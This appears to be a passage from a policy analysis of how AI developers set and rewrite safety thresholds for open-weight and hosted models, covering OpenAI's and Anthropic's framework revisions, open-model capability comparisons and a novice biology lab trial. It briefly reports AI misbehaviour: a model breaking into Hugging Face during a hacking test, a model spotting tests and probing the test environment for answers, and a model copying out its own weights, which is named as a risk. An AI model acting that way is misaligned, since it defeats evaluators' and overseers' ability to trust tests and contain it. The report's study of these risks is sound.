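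Recording the cumulative contribution, as DeepSeek's policy requires, would at least make the creep visible. In the example, the record would show 2 points after the first release, 12 after the sixth and 20 after the tenth. This works only if developers count from the same starting point and include one another's releases. If ten companies each published one model and counted only their own, each company's record would show 2 points.

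A limit on the cumulative figure would stop the process. If the limit were 10 points above the original 40, the sixth release would fail, but this limit is the same as a fixed threshold of 50.

DeepSeek's tiers resist creep better than the 2-point rule, because any model that matches or exceeds the best open one needs a red-line analysis. With a red line at 52, DeepSeek should not publish the sixth model in the series. But if another company publishes it, and other developers' open models go on to reach 60, a later DeepSeek model that scores 55 will be L1. The red lines therefore restrain a developer while it has the best open model, but have much less effect once other developers' models have passed those lines.

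### Why a developer might still use a relative threshold

A developer that withholds a model when others don't may prevent no harm. Suppose its fixed threshold is 50, its new model scores 55, and another company has already published one that scores 60. If the two models are substitutes, withholding the weaker one doesn't reduce what attackers can do. But researchers lose a model to study, and organisations that can't send their data to an outside server lose one they could have run themselves. The other company also faces less competition.

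The Frontier Model Forum makes a version of this argument on behalf of developers. It says that a standard fixed at one date could handicap a company whose competitors use weaker safeguards, and that companies may be unable to keep to such a standard unless the whole industry has standards. Google's framework likewise described some precautions as recommendations for the industry as a whole, because they would do much less good if only some companies adopted them. However, a company might lose customers by withholding a model and still protect people by doing so.

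Relative thresholds can also be stricter than fixed ones. If a fixed threshold is 70 and the frontier models score 50, a new model that scores 55 gets no special attention, but under DeepSeek's rules it would be L3. A relative threshold is useful when nobody knows what score is dangerous, because a developer can still tell that its model is more capable than any before it and examine it more closely. This supports using comparisons to decide how carefully to examine a model, but not skipping the examination when a stronger model exists.

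The argument that restraint is futile is strongest for a developer whose model is well behind an open one that is just as cheap, easy to use and adaptable. It fails for the developer of the strongest open model, because attackers have no equivalent alternative. If that developer holds back and a competitor publishes a similar model four months later, the restraint has delayed the added harm by four months. In the case of hacking, defenders could use that time to patch software if they have access to a model good enough to find the flaws.

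## How developers have rewritten their thresholds, and whether competition explains it

A relative threshold can rise without anyone editing it, because a competitor may release a more capable model that becomes the new reference. A fixed threshold changes only when its developer rewrites the framework, as OpenAI and Anthropic have done since 2023. Competition is one possible reason, since a company that expects its rivals to release similar models with fewer precautions may relax its own rules to keep up.

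Whether an edit relaxes a framework depends on which part it changes. Suppose a developer has a hacking threshold of 60, and its new model scores 65, give or take 8 points. The developer could edit the framework in four ways to allow the model.

| What the developer edits | How it could make room for the model |
|---|---|
| The level of ability | Raise the threshold to 70 |
| The fields covered | Stop setting a threshold for hacking |
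| The evidence needed | Count a model as over the threshold only if its whole margin of error is above 60 |
| The response required | Ask for a published report where the old rule required a halt |

Only the first edit raises L(t), but all four let the developer release the model. Edits to the same parts of a framework can also make it stricter, or just clearer.

The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) distinguishes capability thresholds, which identify abilities that could enable extreme harm, from limits on acceptable training or deployment. A company can therefore release more dangerous models without changing its capability thresholds if it accepts more risk at deployment.

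### OpenAI's 2023 and 2025 frameworks

In its first framework, OpenAI (2023) graded models Low, Medium, High or Critical in four fields: hacking, weapons (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), persuasion, and model autonomy. It could deploy only models that scored Medium or below with safeguards in place. The second version, from April 2025, keeps only High and Critical because, OpenAI says, Low and Medium had played no part in how it carried out the policy.

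In both versions, High is the practical limit for an open release because users can remove a published model's safeguards. The limit therefore depends on which abilities OpenAI counts as High and which fields it grades.

| Part of the framework | December 2023 | April 2025 | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, High | Helps people with basic training make a weapon, or "enables an expert to develop a novel threat vector" | Helps novices make a known threat, compared with the tools of 2021 | Clearer for novices, looser for experts |
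| Biology, Critical | Includes a model that lets "anyone" make a known threat | Covers only highly dangerous new threats and full automation | Looser |
| Hacking, High | "High-value exploits against hardened targets" | "Operationally relevant vulnerabilities" | Probably tighter |
| Hacking, Critical | Zero-days "across all software projects" | Zero-days "in many hardened real-world critical systems" | Tighter |
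| AI research, Critical | Fully autonomous research, such as finding one way to double efficiency | A superhuman research agent, or progress at five times the 2024 speed for several months | Looser |
| Fields | Persuasion, nuclear and radiological weapons, and self-replication all have thresholds | None of these has a threshold | Looser |

In 2023, a model reached OpenAI's High threshold if it helped a biology expert develop a new kind of threat, even a weak one, because OpenAI saw weak new threats as an early sign of catastrophic ones. Since 2025, help with new threats counts only toward the Critical threshold, and only if the threat is highly dangerous. A model that helped experts with weaker new threats but didn't help novices would now cross neither threshold.

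The new wording for novices is less likely to drift because it uses 2021 as the baseline. The 2023 text referred to "meaningfully improved assistance" without saying what it was an improvement on.

OpenAI dropped nuclear risks because, it argues, making a nuclear weapon takes classified knowledge, fissile material and specialised equipment, and nobody can study the problem fully outside a classified setting. It dropped persuasion because the risk did not fit its definition of severe harm, which is thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. According to *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI now handles persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning with its tools, and investigations of influence operations.

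Those substitutes offer little protection once a model's weights are published. The 2023 framework would have stopped the release of an open model that could sway opinion as effectively as a "country-wide change agent", but the 2025 version has no threshold that such a model would cross.

OpenAI also changed the evidence it collects. Its first framework called for testing versions fine-tuned for each kind of misuse, and for new tests whenever effective compute (computing power adjusted for better methods) more than doubled. The second ties most testing to deployments, and whether fine-tuned versions are tested depends on how much access users will get. This loosened the rules for hosted models, but releasing weights still calls for testing fine-tuned versions.

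OpenAI also changed how it checks safeguards. It used to rerun its capability tests on the model with safeguards in place and require a result of Medium or lower. It now calls that approach flawed and has its Safety Advisory Group assess a report on how well each safeguard works. The report can cover weaknesses that a capability test would miss, but outsiders have no score to compare with a fixed limit.

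### The clause on competitors

The 2025 version added the clause that lets OpenAI relax its safeguards after a competitor's release. To do so, OpenAI must rigorously confirm that the release has happened, judge that the overall risk would not meaningfully rise, and announce the change. It must also keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's and share information to prove that they are.

The requirement to stay more protective works differently for hosted and open models. If a competitor published the weights of a High-capability model, users could remove its safeguards, so almost any filter on OpenAI's servers would be more protective. OpenAI could then relax its hosted safeguards a great deal and still comply. But if OpenAI published the weights of its own High-capability model, users could remove its safeguards just as easily, so the requirement, read literally, would not permit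 the release.

OpenAI did not need the clause for gpt-oss, which it judged to be below High, and did not invoke it in its announcements about Astra.

### Astra and the rewrite of August 2026

In its 2025 framework, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the document again before any of its models reached Critical. On 7 August 2026, before any such update, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its model Astra had Critical ability in hacking. On 18 August, it announced that it would "evolve" the framework to cover safeguards throughout training and deployment.

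OpenAI also changed its rules after an accident in which another unreleased model broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a hacking test. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model because, according to chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, it had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI then required monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as its GPT-5.6 Sol undergoes reinforcement learning or evaluation that involves tools. It estimated that monitoring would take about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models.

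On 1 September, OpenAI rated Astra as Critical for hacking, the first model it had given that rating, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). OpenAI based the rating on benchmark results and expert-led assessments. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write exploits for known flaws. Because Astra might have seen the answers in training, OpenAI built a new version of the test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In the expert-led assessments, it also broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system.

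The 2025 edit may have made this designation easier. Exploits against a browser and an operating system fall well short of "all software projects", the 2023 wording. Under that wording, Astra might have qualified only through the other half of the definition. That half, which the edit didn't change, covers new kinds of attack carried out from a general goal.

The required response was less settled. The framework required OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards, but gave detailed examples only for High models. OpenAI delayed parts of the work for several weeks, then described what a Critical model needs in the same announcement in which it declared Astra ready for release. A small group of testers would be the first to get access to the model's most advanced hacking abilities. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get around its safeguards, Astra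 refused 91.5% of hacking requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI's new monitoring and security rules tightened its response but did not change the capability threshold. OpenAI said it made the changes because of the Hugging Face break-in, the Astra results and rapid progress in its own research. On 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described the company's safeguards from training to deployment, but as of early December OpenAI does not appear to have published new thresholds.

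### Anthropic's nine versions

Anthropic's main models are hosted, so its Responsible Scaling Policy doesn't determine which weights reach the public. The policy matters here mostly as a template, since GovAI counts eleven other companies that adopted similar frameworks. The policy's security rules also matter somewhat for open weights, because anyone who stole a hosted model's weights could publish them.

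The changes since 2023 go in both directions.

| Version | What Anthropic changed | Part of the policy | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | A model that can survive and copy itself unaided now prompts more testing, where it used to trigger stronger safeguards | Response | Looser |
| 2.0 | Informal estimates replace a sixfold buffer below each threshold | Evidence | Looser |
| 2.0 | A new threshold covers models that greatly speed up AI research | Fields | Tighter |
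| 2.1, March 2025 | A new threshold covers help for moderately resourced state weapons programmes | Level | Tighter |
| 2.2, May 2025 | Security rules no longer have to stop sophisticated insiders | Response | Looser |
| 3.0, February 2026 | The promise to pause disappears | Response | Looser |
| 3.0 | Sabotage by AI systems comes in, and nuclear and radiological weapons go out | Fields | Mixed |
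| 3.2, April 2026 | Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, can demand outside review of risk reports | Evidence | Tighter |
| 3.3, May 2026 | The threshold for new biological and chemical weapons gets a new definition | Level | Mixed |
| 3.4, July 2026 | The threshold for automated AI research gets a narrower definition | Level | Clearer, but looser in one case |

The sixfold buffer was a written safety margin, the kind of allowance an open release needs most. In the change log of its current policy, Anthropic explains that the science of testing was not mature enough to determine how large such a buffer should be. That is a fair objection to the number six, but outsiders could have checked whether Anthropic kept to a fixed buffer, and they can't do that with an informal estimate.

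*Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a critical comparison of the two texts, points out another loss in the same rewrite. The old policy also aimed to contain a model that might copy its own weights out of the company, while the new one dealt only with theft by people.

Anthropic dropped protection against sophisticated insiders from its security standard in May 2025, the same month it first put the standard into force. The timing suggests the company may have been unable to meet the original requirement. Its stated reason was that few employees could steal the weights, and that the biological danger comes mainly from many people getting access to a model without safeguards.

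### Dropping the promise to pause

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy made the largest change. In version 2.2, Anthropic described the policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate protections. In version 3.0, Anthropic sets out what the whole industry should do at each threshold but adds that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It promises to keep its existing protections against misuse for weapons, publish regular risk reports and pursue a public list of safety goals.

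GovAI found that Anthropic's original 2023 policy already allowed the company to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version extended this exception to cases where any competitor was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. Anthropic therefore used to have strict rules that it could relax if competitors were careless, whereas it now has weaker rules that it promises to strengthen in circumstances described in an appendix.

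| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor is close | To delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument for safety | To match or exceed those competitors' protections, and to delay until it does |
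| A competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a serious effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

A model counts as highly capable if it crosses the threshold for automated AI research. Neither promise to delay applies if just one close competitor has weak protections, which may well be the most likely situation. Since April 2026, the policy has stated that Anthropic might also pause in other cases, at its own discretion.

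Anthropic explains the change mainly as a collective action problem. If one careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful companies set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research at the frontier. In a separate announcement, Anthropic (2026) gives three further reasons:

- Tests had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory study did not settle the question, and stronger models were available by the time such studies finished.
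- Governments had moved slowly and were giving priority to competitiveness and growth.
- Some of the protections planned for later levels might be impossible for one company. RAND, a research organisation, had concluded that stopping the most capable state hackers from stealing weights was not currently possible.

According to GovAI, another reason for the change was that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger very expensive protections or a pause. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design such policies in 2023 and led the work on version 3.0, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that one of their original aims was to force developers to work urgently on protections. Making developers reluctant to admit what their models can do works against that aim.

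The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* calls the change a "walk-back" and urges Anthropic to reverse it. The institute also wants numerical thresholds tied to levels of risk. GovAI's reviewers disliked the new version at first but came to prefer it to a promise they had never expected Anthropic to keep. They still worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without the added transparency.

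One early result favours the new approach. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company met its goal of building an automated system to find ways around its biological safeguards in October 2026, almost three months early. But the goal was not binding, and Anthropic could reach it without giving up a release.

### The thresholds Anthropic did move

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy mostly changed what the company does when a model reaches a threshold, but it also removed one threshold. Under the previous version, if a model could do the work of an entry-level AI researcher at Anthropic, the company had to publish a case that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. The first threshold for AI research now comes later, when AI roughly doubles the speed of progress.

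Anthropic redefined that threshold twice more, in April and July 2026. Under the July version, a model crosses the threshold only if the overall rate of progress is double the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. A model does not cross it if AI speeds up research but other factors slow it down enough to keep the overall rate constant. Anthropic says it wanted to capture the start of rapid self-improvement and had found this hard to define.

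The biology edit in May is harder to classify because it requires a more capable model but covers less destructive weapons. Version 3.0 covered models that could "significantly help" an expert-backed team make new weapons, with potential damage far beyond that of COVID-19. Version 3.3 covers models that can "functionally substitute" for scarce world-leading specialists, with consequences comparable to COVID-19 or worse. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists both the biology and the AI research edits among the changes since its previous report.

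On 10 November 2026, Anthropic announced in a filing for its stock-market listing that it had met the AI research threshold, so if it had been rewriting the threshold to avoid crossing it, the attempt failed. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that the decision was "based on what we expect from future models". A day earlier, Anthropic had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though the company was uncertain about this.

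By November, however, the declaration had much milder consequences for Anthropic than it would have had a year before, because it no longer came with a promise to pause. This fits both Karnofsky's argument that a severe response discourages honest declarations and the critics' view that Anthropic can now cross an important threshold without pausing.

### Developers that publish weights

Google DeepMind, Meta, Amazon and NVIDIA all publish the weights of some models, and all four are among the twelve companies that *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists as having frameworks. Mistral, a French company known for its open-weight models, was not on that list in December 2025. Developers without published thresholds have none to loosen, so a history of rewritten frameworks leaves out some of the companies whose releases matter most.

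Meta's framework covers hacking and chemical and biological weapons. The company's *Our Approach to Frontier AI* (2025) presents the framework alongside an argument for open release, which it calls "essential for cementing America's position" in technology, economic growth and national security. The framework thus had a competitive purpose from the start. It is difficult to attribute any one threshold to competition because there is no earlier version without that purpose to compare it with.

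Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework* has a single rule for public deployment. If a model meets or exceeds a Critical Capability Threshold, the company will not deploy it publicly without appropriate protections. The thresholds cover weapons of mass destruction, offensive hacking and automated AI research. The rule makes no obvious allowance for models with published weights, whose protections users can remove.

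Amazon released the weights of a model called Ergo on 1 December 2026 and pitched it as an American alternative to Chinese models, according to The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026). Amazon does not appear to have published an assessment of Ergo against its thresholds in the first days after the release. Without one, outsiders can't tell whether Ergo was far below the thresholds or whether their wording made a difference.

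### Do competitors' releases create pressure?

The argument that competition loosens thresholds and leads to the release of dangerous models has three premises: competitors' releases put pressure on a developer, the developer changes the wording of its framework in response, and the new wording allows the release of a model that the old wording would have blocked.

There is good evidence that developers face competitive pressure. Meta and Amazon both presented open releases as a way to keep America competitive. On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairs of two US House committees published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models, which The Record describes in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). The chairs found that startups and large companies are adopting these models because they are cheap, effective and easy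 to customise. The chairs regard this as a security risk, and want to keep the models out of federal contract work and build up American open models.

All of this gives American developers reasons to publish weights, but they could respond with a model that is cheaper, faster or easier to customise and still well below any dangerous level. Competition puts pressure on a threshold only when customers want a dangerous ability, such as hacking, or one closely tied to it, such as programming.

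### Did the pressure change the wording?

Anthropic says the collective action problem was the main reason for version 3.0 of its policy, and OpenAI wrote competitors' behaviour into its rules on safeguards. This is strong evidence that competition influenced what each company requires when a model reaches a threshold.

But both companies were responding partly to what they thought competitors might do. Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared, in which it paused while less careful companies continued, "has not yet arisen". OpenAI's clause likewise describes something another developer might do. Neither company said that a particular release had forced it to change its rules. A developer that expects competitors to be careless may weaken its promises before any of them has acted carelessly, and competitors may then cite those weaker promises to justify weakening their own.

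Competition explains the changes to levels of ability less well. OpenAI's 2025 rewrite tightened its hacking definitions, even though loosening them would have helped it most commercially, since customers pay for the programming skill that comes with hacking ability. The clearest loosening of a level was in biology, where the market for helping experts develop new threats is presumably small.

Explanations other than competition fit many of these edits at least as well. Developers made some because tests were ambiguous or definitions had problems, as with Anthropic's repeated attempts to define automated AI research. They made others because they changed their minds about the danger. In 2024, for example, Anthropic concluded that the early forms of self-replication it had been watching for did not call for its next level of safeguards. Anthropic may have been right, though a company under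 commercial pressure has a motive to find such arguments convincing.

Companies also copy each other. OpenAI says Meta's framework helped shape its criteria for which risks to track, including the requirement that a risk be new. OpenAI also now uses reports similar to ones that Anthropic introduced. A competitor's document can therefore change a threshold without any commercial pressure, and poor ideas can spread this way as easily as good ones.

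Like competition, new laws could lead developers to weaken their commitments. California now requires large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish, which gives a cautious company a reason to promise less. This explanation is weaker for Anthropic. GovAI notes that the company had put its legal obligations in a separate compliance document, so it could have kept a stricter voluntary policy.

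Several developers became stricter despite intense competition. OpenAI slowed its most advanced training in August 2026. Moonshot and Tencent cut hacking material from the training of open models that autumn, and DeepSeek drafted conditions for releasing its strongest models. Fear of regulation or of a public accident may have motivated them more than concern for safety.

### Did the new wording let a model through?

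The best open release for testing the last premise is gpt-oss, because OpenAI published it in August 2025, less than four months after rewriting its framework. When OpenAI made the changes in April, it reported that even its most advanced models, without safeguards, were not yet capable enough to pose severe risks in areas such as biology and hacking. If that was right, none of them needed a looser threshold at the time. The fine-tuned gpt-oss later performed worse overall than o3, which OpenAI had also judged to be below High.

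Under the older wording, gpt-oss could still have crossed the threshold for helping experts with new biological threats or the one for persuasion. OpenAI used the newer definitions when it decided to release the model, so its conclusion that the model was below High doesn't show whether it would have crossed either older threshold. Still, nothing published suggests that gpt-oss could help experts invent new threats or sway opinion across a whole country.

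For hosted models, the new wording may have mattered more. Under its 2023 rules, OpenAI could have released Astra only if the model, with its safeguards in place, scored Medium or lower when the capability tests were repeated. In 2026, OpenAI had to conclude that the safeguards sufficiently reduced the risk. Astra's refusals might have lowered its score enough to pass the older test too, but OpenAI published no such score. Anthropic's November declaration is similar. Its earlier policy would have required the company to put the required protections in place or stop, and it now has more freedom to continue.

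No open release is known to have passed only because its developer loosened a written threshold. Competition has affected open releases more visibly through relative thresholds, which need no rewriting. Thinking Machines Lab could defend releasing Inkling partly because similar open models already existed, and OpenAI's case for releasing gpt-oss became easier to make when two strong Chinese models came out during its tests. To show whether an edit changed the outcome, a developer would have to assess the same model under the old and new wording and publish both results. None of the companies discussed here is known to have done this for an open release.

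## Whether open models have passed earlier thresholds, and whether those thresholds were too low

Open-weight models can pass an unchanged threshold by catching up with the hosted models that first reached it. In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each turned on stronger biological safeguards for the first time, Anthropic in May for Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI in July for ChatGPT agent. If the open models of 2026 are as capable in biology as those two systems, anyone can now download an ability that both companies put behind filters and monitoring. In that case, either open models have become dangerous or the two companies were more cautious than they needed to be.

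### The hosted models that triggered safeguards

At the time, Anthropic sorted its safeguards into numbered levels and had released all its earlier models under AI Safety Level 2 (ASL-2). ASL-3 added filters against weapons-related requests and tighter security for the weights. A model needed ASL-3 if it could give people with basic technical training significant help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In its system card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic reports six biology tests, each with a warning level.

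| Test | Warning level | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Planning trial, in which people have up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon | 5 times the score of people with only the internet (up to 2.8 times is acceptable) | 2.53 times |
| Two long virology tasks that the model does as an agent | Above 80% (below 50% rules the ability out) | 83% and 72% |
| Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) | 22.1%, the experts' average | Above |
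| 33 questions about biological weapons | Better than experts on 27 | Better on 17 |
| Getting a dangerous DNA order past suppliers' checks | Complete success for one pathogen | None |
| Four sets of laboratory questions from LAB-Bench | Human level on all four | Human level on three |

Opus 4 clearly reached the warning level only on the VCT and one of the virology tasks. SecureBio, which made the VCT, says its 322 questions are mostly about troubleshooting laboratory work. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* presents the results as grounds for alarm because several models outperformed most human virologists. But Claude Sonnet 3.7, an older model, had also beaten the experts' average, and Anthropic had judged that it did not need ASL-3.

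The planning trial had only 8 to 10 people in each group. Those using Opus 4 scored 63% on average and those with only the internet scored 25%, each plus or minus 13 points. The ratio of the two averages was 2.53, which Anthropic considered too close to its limit of 2.8 to rule out the need for ASL-3. If the 13-point range describes the uncertainty in the averages, the true ratio could be anywhere from about 1.3 to 6.3.

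OpenAI published the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) on 17 July for ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and run programs. Semafor's *OpenAI warns its latest model raises bioterror risk* (2025) reported that the company treated the model as High in biology because it might help novices. *Risky Business*, from NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praises OpenAI for choosing that rating without definitive evidence of risk. Three weeks after publishing the system card, OpenAI also treated the reasoning version of GPT-5 as High in biology.

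### How the open models of 2026 compare

No evaluator appears to have published results for a 2026 open model on the full set of tests that Anthropic or OpenAI used. The planning trial needs human participants, and the weapons questions are too sensitive to publish. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, offers the best substitute because it gives open and hosted models the same tests. CAISI (2026) found in April that the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, a model that OpenAI had treated as High in biology eight months earlier. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) describes that open model as similar to GPT-5.2.

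| | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 (hosted) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released | April 2026 | June 2026 | February 2026 |
| Closest OpenAI model overall | GPT-5 (August 2025) | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | Not given |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 90% | 91% | 91% |
| Olympiad science questions (FrontierScience) | 74% | 75% | 72% |
| Hacking challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 32%, estimated from a subset | 39% | 46% |
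| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench) | 44% | 42% | 60% |

CAISI combines the results of many tests into one rating for each model. A model with rating s solves a task of difficulty d with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((d − s)/400))

Each additional 400 rating points multiplies the odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro is rated 800 and Opus 4.6 is rated 999, so the odds for Opus 4.6 are about 3.1 times as high. Opus 4.6 should solve about 76% of the tasks that DeepSeek V4 Pro has an even chance of solving.

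The rating gives equal weight to hacking, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It does not cover biological weapons, so a model could match GPT-5's overall rating and still be weaker in that field.

On the two science tests, both open models are about level with Opus 4.6, which came out nine months after Opus 4. That suggests the open models have at least as much general science knowledge as Opus 4. But both tests are public, and CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro looked much stronger on the tests its developer had chosen than on CAISI's own set. On PortBench, which is private, the two open models trail Opus 4.6 by 16 points or more.

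CAISI also asked GLM-5.2 and US models sensitive biology questions, and GLM-5.2 answered more often and in more detail. This shows that GLM-5.2 has weaker safeguards. It doesn't show how much the model knows about biological weapons, because CAISI did not score whether the answers were correct.

Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), which covers the August version of the model, provides more direct evidence on biology. DeepSeek paid for the assessment, but Concordia AI designed and ran the tests, and DeepSeek could not change or veto the findings. The model beat human baselines on selected biology tests. Concordia AI thinks the model may make it easier to troubleshoot laboratory work and to interpret DNA and protein sequences. Anthropic had tested Opus 4 on similar skills.

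Concordia AI compared the model with GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, so the results don't directly show whether it matches models from 2025. The model's dangerous abilities were below those of the best open and hosted models in all five areas tested, so other open models may be more capable in biology.

The tests could also have missed some ability, because Concordia AI used the model only through an API and did not retrain the weights. Concordia AI found that the model often recognised some well-known tests as tests, and sometimes looked for answers or weaknesses in the test environment instead of solving the problem. Attempts to get around the model's safeguards lowered its safety scores by 40 to 65 points out of 100. External filters restored 18 to 47 points, with the largest gain in biology, but those filters do not come with downloaded weights.

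Evaluators have published more on hacking. In February 2026, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, tested models on 32 simulated targets, allowing five attempts at each. The best open model, GLM-4.7, scored 0.166 out of 1, and the best hosted one, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored 0.335. No model completed the hardest exercise, which required breaking into one network and then using it to reach another. (Liu and colleagues also write that no model got past a web firewall, but their results table credits three models with doing so once in three challenges.)

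By July, an open model, Kimi K3, had completed a different exercise of this kind. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 finished UK AISI's 32-step network attack in one of ten attempts. The best hosted models finished it in six or seven. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes similar progress on one test, CyScenarioBench. Every publicly evaluated model scored zero at the end of 2025, hosted models began to solve some of it in early 2026, and K3 has since solved some of it too.

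Kimi K3 is still far below the level at which OpenAI rated Astra Critical. It scored 32% on ExploitBench, compared with Astra's 100%. K3 did not run code of its own choosing on the target in any of 41 tasks, while the most capable models in the institutes' comparison did so in 20 on average. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) concludes that even frontier models can't yet carry out a complete attack on a well-defended target on their own.

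Open models have therefore very probably caught up with the hosted models of mid-2025 in general ability. They have probably caught up in biology too, but no published test settles it.

### Why matching Claude Opus 4 does not prove danger

Anthropic never found that Opus 4 had crossed its threshold. When it announced the new protections, it wrote that it had "not yet determined" whether the model needed them. According to its fuller report, Opus 4 had done so much better than Sonnet 3.7 on important tests that Anthropic could no longer rule out that it needed them.

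Suppose a threshold is 60 on a made-up scale, and a developer's tests put a model somewhere between 50 and 70. The developer can't say whether the model is safe or dangerous, because it could be on either side of 60. If an open model gets the same results, those results don't show whether it has passed the threshold either.

Soon after the release of Opus 4, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025) guessed in *When is it important that open-weight models aren’t released?* that there was a 35% chance that OpenAI's o3, with good elicitation, was above the level at which a model substantially helps amateurs with such weapons.

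Anthropic could leave open whether the model had passed the threshold because, as it mentioned in the announcement, it could remove the filters later if the model turned out to be below it. A developer about to publish weights needs evidence that the whole range is below 60, so a model that only matches Opus 4 should fail the developer's test even though it may turn out to be harmless.

### What novices achieved in a laboratory

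In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) directly tested whether models like Opus 4 help beginners. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks of practical experience with the main methods. They randomly assigned 76 to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet plus the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Those models included Opus 4 and o3, with their safety filters switched off.

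The participants worked in a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions in the summer of 2025. Their five tasks together resembled the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers told them what to achieve but not how, and they had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The main question was how many would complete the three core tasks of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus.

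| Outcome | With AI models | Internet only | P-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% (4 people) | 6.6% (5 people) | 0.759 |
| Growing cells, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% | 0.059 |
| Growing cells, those who attended nearly every session | 79.7% | 62.5% | 0.025 |

The P-value is the probability of a result at least this favourable to the AI group if the models made no difference. By the usual standard of 0.05, the study did not show that the models helped people complete the core tasks. They may have helped with growing cells, which the AI group also managed about six days sooner. But the only significant difference in success rates was in a subset of participants, and Hong and colleagues compared several outcomes, so that difference could be due to chance.

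The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked in the four tasks after basic pipetting. In an analysis they had not planned in advance, the researchers pooled all five tasks and estimated that the models made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74 to 2.62 times, so the models might have lowered the chance of success or more than doubled it.

The models seem to have helped mostly early in a task. They could give step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but they often suggested the wrong sequences and materials for assembling DNA. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video shows what a technique looks like.

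People who used the models more did no better, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine. Beginners may also not know when an answer is wrong or what to ask next. The trial can't show whether the models lacked useful ability or the participants lacked the skill to get it out of them.

The trial was also too small for such a hard set of tasks. Hong and colleagues had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish the core tasks. Because so few participants succeeded, they calculate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Doubling the odds would raise the completion rate from 6.6% to about 12.4%.

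Other features of the trial make its result hard to apply to a real attacker. Participants had eight weeks and could not study the subject or use the models outside their sessions. A determined group could take longer and learn to use the models better. But it would also have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory and join the separate tasks into one project, which the participants did not have to do. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate.

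The trial is now more relevant to open models than to the newest hosted ones. DeepSeek V4 Pro's overall ability was close to that of GPT-5, which participants could use for about the last two weeks of the trial. The trial is therefore some evidence that publishing V4 Pro in April 2026 did not make virus work easy for beginners, at least with the tools of the time. It is much less reassuring about stronger models, such as GLM-5.2 or those released since.

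### What the record of misuse can show

Developers can't see what people do with downloaded weights, so evidence of misuse is mostly indirect. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* suggests looking at abuse of similar hosted models, altered versions that people share publicly, and incident reports.

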